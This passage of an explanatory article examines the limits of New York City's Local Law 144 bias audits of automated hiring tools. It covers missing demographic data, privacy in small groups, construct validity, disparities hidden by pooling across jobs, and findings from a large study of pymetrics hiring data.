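Refusals to state race distort a group's selection rate only if the people who refuse are selected at a different rate from those who answer. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.80. If 20 of the Black applicants do not state their race and the tool selects 8 of them, the recorded rate for Black applicants is still 40%. If it selects only 4 of them, the recorded rate rises to 36 of 80, or 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.90, so the audit shows half the actual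 gap.

The adopted rules require auditors to report how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown. The city's résumé-screening sample leaves out 250 people and includes 2,571 in the calculations. Only 17 of those included are Native American women. If ten of the people left out were also Native American women, and the tool had rejected all ten, the group's ratio would fall to 0.50. The rules do not require auditors to report the selection rate of the unknown group, which would at least show whether people who gave no answer did worse overall.

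Lenders often fill such gaps by estimating race from a person's surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method works best where neighbourhoods are segregated. Parity told the DCWP that it worked poorly in New York, because a postcode there might contain as many Black John Smiths as white ones. Wrong labels usually mix the groups, which makes their selection rates look more alike. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the true ratio is 0.80. If the two groups are the same size and the method mislabels a fifth of each, the measured rates become 48% and 42%, and the ratio rises to 0.875. Errors that follow some other pattern could exaggerate the difference.

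The DCWP dealt with this by barring inferred data from bias audits. An employer without enough demographic records may use other employers' data, subject to conditions, or test data. For test data, the DCWP requires only an explanation of the source. Chen had asked for minimum efforts to collect demographic information, limits on its use and rules for keeping it. The adopted rules set no minimum for collection, so an employer that doesn't ask applicants for demographic information may end up with an audit based on people who never applied.

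### When a group has one member

Better records create a privacy problem, particularly under a law that requires figures for combinations of sex and race. Chen's extreme example was an audit reporting that an employer hired 0 of 1 applicants in a category. Anyone who knows that the person applied can learn that they were rejected. An audit also reveals the outcome for everyone in a larger group when the selection rate is 0% or 100%.

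He suggested leaving out very small groups or using *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to published figures so that no one person's data can change them much. If two data sets differ in one person's record, the probability of any given published result can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

Chen told the city in October 2022 that he had "very preliminary research" on using this in audits. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022), published the following month, describes a related leak. It considers companies whose developers may not see applicants' race or sex but may ask a compliance team how large the gap between groups is. A developer can submit two models that differ only in their decision about one person. Suppose the data contain 60 men and 40 women, and the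 second model accepts someone whom the first rejected. The men's rate rises by 1/60 if that person is a man, and the women's rate rises by 1/40 if that person is a woman, so the change in the gap reveals the person's sex.

With enough such queries, a developer could work out which group each person in the data belongs to. The researchers proposed adding noise suited to the particular data set and tested this on census-based and artificial data. In one test with 100 people, the noise prevented the leak even as the number of queries grew. But that test used an ε of 100, which gives an extremely weak formal privacy guarantee.

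Hamman and colleagues note that their approach could extend to outside auditors, but they did not test it in a real audit. In the leak they study, a developer who knows the decisions learns a person's group, while in Chen's example, a reader of a bias audit who knows the person's group learns the decision. Outsiders who see only a yearly table also have far fewer chances to compare answers than a developer does.

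Noise would also distort the ratio most for the smallest groups. A common way to protect a count, with ε set at 1, typically changes it by about 1.4 people. That hardly matters for 215 of 412 white men, but for 7 of 17 women it would move the impact ratio by about 0.16, enough to put it well above or well below 0.8.

The city chose to let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why. The 17 women are 0.7% of the sample, so an auditor could now drop the ratio of 0.789 that Chen objected to, although the DCWP left it in its own table. But the limit is a percentage, so groups of four people in the culture-fit sample must stay in because they make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants. Among 368,536 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 7,000, which is more than enough people for a reliable ratio.

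The exclusion does not solve the privacy problem either. The summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for any group the auditor leaves out. If the tool rejected the only applicant in a category, the employer would have to publish a count of 1 and a rate of 0%.

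## What an audit of group outcomes leaves untested

Accurate selection rates for large groups still don't show whether a tool is good at choosing people. In January 2023 Chen asked the DCWP to imagine an employer who tosses a coin for each applicant to decide whether to hire them. Every applicant has a 50% chance, so every group has the same expected selection rate. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the impact ratio will almost certainly be close to 1. Chen called this process "trivially unbiased" but arguably unfair, because it ignores applicants' qualifications. He warned that a hiring tool might be "a very expensive coin flip" that performed well on cherry-picked test data.

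Judged only by impact ratios, a coin flip can even look better than a good hiring test. Suppose a transcription job requires fast typing, and 60 of 100 women who apply can type fast enough but only 40 of 100 men can. A perfect typing test would give the men an impact ratio of 0.67, while a coin flip would give them a ratio of about 1.

Parity had made both points to the DCWP in October 2022, after Chen had left the company. It wrote that a tool that "stabs in the dark" could look fair and mislead employers into buying it, and that a sound tool could look biased against men if the women who applied were better qualified.

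### What the score measures

Chen's wider concern was construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. In his October comment to the DCWP, he wrote that no tool can predict something as abstract as "employability", only a number that stands in for it. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a typical design, in which developers give a system the résumés of current employees and a record of their performance, such as sales figures. The system then finds the words that successful employees tend to use.

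Sales figures may depend on who got the best territory, so a model could predict them accurately and still measure selling skill poorly. Developers often check a model by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data and testing the model on it. That would not expose the problem, because the held-back sales figures have the same flaw. Chen also doubted that a résumé or a video recording contains enough information to predict who will suit a job, although employers rely on software most at this early stage, when they have the most applicants.

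The first of Chen's two January recommendations was to extend the law to any data-driven decision system, whether a computer or a person does the calculation. A recruiter who adds up points on paper would then need an audit too. In October, Mike Fetzer had proposed the opposite, that the DCWP remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from its definition. The adopted rules cover only computer-based techniques. Even Chen's broader definition would arguably not cover a real coin toss, because it uses no data about the applicants.

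Second, he recommended that audits test whether a tool's data have enough "predictive signal" to support useful decisions. An auditor could compare the scores of people the employer hired with their later performance. If high scorers did no better than low scorers, the scores would look random. But this is weaker than a test of construct validity, because the model trained on sales figures would pass it. The auditor would also have to ask whether sales figures were a fair measure of the work.

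The New York Civil Liberties Union had asked the DCWP for audits that assess whether the traits a tool measures are necessary for the job's essential functions, and whether the tool measures them in a scientifically valid way. The adopted rules require neither these assessments nor Chen's signal test.

### Precedents in lending and employment law

Chen argued that his proposal had ample precedent. Under fair lending rules, he wrote, a bank could not approve or refuse a loan because of the colour of the applicant's car or their taste in music, since neither bears on creditworthiness. Likewise, federal employment law would not treat an examination as valid unless it tested skills the job requires. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes a similar view of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writing that the question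 for any screening device under the act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

In a disparate impact case, the question of whether a test is valid comes up only after the plaintiffs have shown a disparity. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, an employer can validate a test by showing that scores track job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job needs. The guidelines don't require any of this when a test has no adverse impact. An employer who chose applicants by coin toss would therefore never have to defend the method, since it favors no group. Chen's proposal went further than the employment rules he cited. Banking is the better precedent, because banks check their models before use whether or not groups fare differently.

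In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office wrote that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are "presumptively job-related" and that only irrational or arbitrary practices could create liability. The opinion does not bind the courts. By October the EEOC was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Local Law 144 does not depend on those guidelines, but New York applicants may find it harder to use federal law against a tool that measures the wrong thing.

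### One tool, two employers

A tool can pass an audit at one employer and fail at another without any change to its code. Suppose it advances everyone with five years of unbroken work experience. At one employer, half of the men and half of the women who apply have that experience, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1. At another, 60% of the men and 36% of the women have it, and the ratio is 0.6.

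Chen told the DCWP that auditors must assess discrimination for a specific population. This is difficult because the vendor holds the code and the training data, while the employer holds the data on its applicants. To find out whether the training data resemble those applicants, the two must share records that may reveal people's race or other personal details. A commenter from a vendor, who signed as Stephen H, wrote that employers often chose not to share demographic data even when they had them.

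Chen asked the city to explain how such sharing should work. He also suggested that regulators work with bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build test data sets that represent typical populations. A buyer could then compare two tools on the same people, though this would not show how either tool would treat a particular hospital's applicants. Under the adopted rules, an employer that already uses a tool may rely on an audit of several employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own data. It need not publish a separate result for its own applicants.

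Auditors would also need more than access to the data. Chen wrote that an auditor should be able to reproduce a developer's claims independently, which may require a copy of the live system and a stream of realistic data. Building the copy can be a major engineering job, and the auditor must keep test records out of the real hiring process. This is easier when a vendor freezes its models. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, told the DCWP that its models were "locked" and did not learn from customers' data. If a tool keeps learning, the auditor may be testing a version that employers no longer use.

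### Candidates nobody hired

An employer rarely learns that someone it rejected would have been a good employee, because it only sees how the people it hired perform. Lenders have the same problem with people they refuse, and they call attempts to estimate the missing outcomes *reject inference*.

Suppose an employer hires 50 people on a tool's recommendation and 40 of them (80%) do well. If 80% of all applicants would have done well, hiring at random would have produced about the same result. To tell whether the tool helped, the employer needs to know how some of the rejected candidates would have performed.

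A tool can select men and women at equal rates and still treat them unfairly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 people in each group are qualified. The tool selects the 50 qualified men but picks 50 women at random, of whom about 25 are qualified. The impact ratio is 1, yet the tool has rejected about half of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

Chen proposed either having experts review rejections or running an experiment that changes some of the tool's decisions. He acknowledged that altering a real hiring decision to test software is ethically risky and that hiring the wrong person is costly. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana of Chapman University, who co-wrote a large study of hiring software, similarly suggested that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage to "see how they fare". This is less troubling than rejecting people at random,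 but if interview places are limited, each person let through takes a place from someone else.

### What a vendor can certify

HireVue told the DCWP that vendors should provide independent audits of their products and that customers should be able to rely on them without auditing the tool again. Chen wrote that a vendor could hardly certify that a tool would not discriminate "without making strong assumptions on typical usage". The two positions overlap somewhat, because HireVue also said that someone should keep monitoring the tool with each customer's live data, though it did not ask for that monitoring to be independent. HireVue's approach would spare hundreds of employers the cost of repeating much the same audit, but it could miss discrimination at an employer whose applicants are unusual.

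It is unsettled who is liable if the vendor's audit misses a problem. Chen asked the city to clarify how far employers could shift liability to vendors. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Bana as saying that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". But in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, a federal judge has ruled that a vendor can count as an employer under federal discrimination law when it screens applicants for its clients.

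Chen's own firm offers to certify compliance, which is consistent with his warning if the certificate covers only what the rules require. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no test of validity, so an auditor can confirm that an employer has met its audit and publication duties without promising that the tool is fair. A tool that selected applicants no better than chance could earn the same certificate. If a client wanted assurance about discrimination, Chen would face the limits he described for vendors and could vouch only for the applicants and period he had tested.

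### When one job hides another

Parity gave the DCWP an example of a tool that treats applicants for nursing jobs fairly but discriminates in engineering. If an auditor combines the two, the nursing results can hide the problem. The effect is easiest to see when the two jobs favour opposite groups:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
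| Nursing | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Engineering | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooled results can hide a gap in one field even when no opposite gap in another offsets it. Suppose nursing selects 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men, while engineering selects 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40 in engineering but 0.94 when the two fields are pooled, because nursing has nine times as many applicants.

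Pooling two jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither. An employer might select half of the applicants for one job and a tenth for the other, with equal rates for men and women in each. Women will then have a lower overall selection rate if a larger share of women than men apply for the second job.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, May 2026) showed how much a pooled figure can obscure. The study used records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were likely to reject the others without further review.

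The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers' contract let pymetrics remove confidential information, but not findings, before publication. The researchers separately examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only when a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for false alarms across hundreds of tests.

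| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Shortfall in recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 | 0.8% | 1,519 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 | 1.6% | 647 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 | 25.9% | 11,513 |

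The pooled ratios are all well above 0.8, but about 10% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and about 5% on Asian applicants. The shortfall is how many more of a group's applications pymetrics would have recommended at those positions if it had selected the group at the same rate as the most selected race. It is largest for Asian applicants because they applied far more often. As a share of all the group's applications, it was larger for Black applicants (7.5%) than for Asian applicants (3.8%).

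Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of *applications*, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

Even grouping jobs by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In business and finance, 14% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, but their impact ratio for the whole occupational group was 0.83. Comparing applicants by sex alone showed adverse impact on women at only 17 positions and on men at one. But comparing them by sex and race together showed that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women.

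Researchers at pymetrics had published selection rates pooled across positions and employers, and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Neither of these earlier reviews measured how each model treated the people who applied. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

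Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and note that the city's own example of an audit using several employers' data appears to merge all of it. Their findings directly support Parity's warning, and also Chen's more general point that a result for one population may not hold for another. Bana told Smith that the study had no causal evidence to explain the disparities, though she guessed that behaviour in the games was acting as a proxy for race. Some positions may also have fallen outside US law, since the most common city in the data was London.

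The researchers in the study also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 applicants through 495 models. They obtained results for only 939 because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years. Rerunning old models was therefore mostly possible, but only with the vendor's cooperation.

The researchers could not test Chen's coin-toss argument because they had no independent measure of how well applicants, recommended or not, would do the job. They did find that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation at all, more than they would expect if the decisions were independent. But pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and a coin tossed once per person and reused for that long would also produce repeated rejections. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the models detected something real about applicants. The racial gaps are harder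 to attribute to chance. They suggest that the models picked up real differences in how people played, but they don't show that those differences mattered for the work.

### A later audit of the same software

BABL AI audited the pymetrics platform for Harver under Local Law 144 in July 2025 and passed it. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes the results. The audit pooled applications from 2024 into a single set of tables. Black applicants now had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, and Asian applicants had an impact ratio of 0.914. The calculations left out 317,513 people whose race was unknown, about two-thirds of the total.

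Harver may have fixed the disparities at individual positions since 2022, but these tables cannot show whether it did. In the earlier data, the pooled ratio for Asian applicants was also 0.914, even though 47 positions had an adverse impact on them.

Harver ran the tests itself. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and observed some of the procedures, which falls short of the independent reproduction Chen described. BABL AI stated that it had not certified the model as "bias-free", but the summary for customers says the findings ensure that "our tools are fair and unbiased". BABL AI's criteria went beyond the legal minimum to cover governance and risk assessment, but none required Harver to show that people with higher scores did better at the job.
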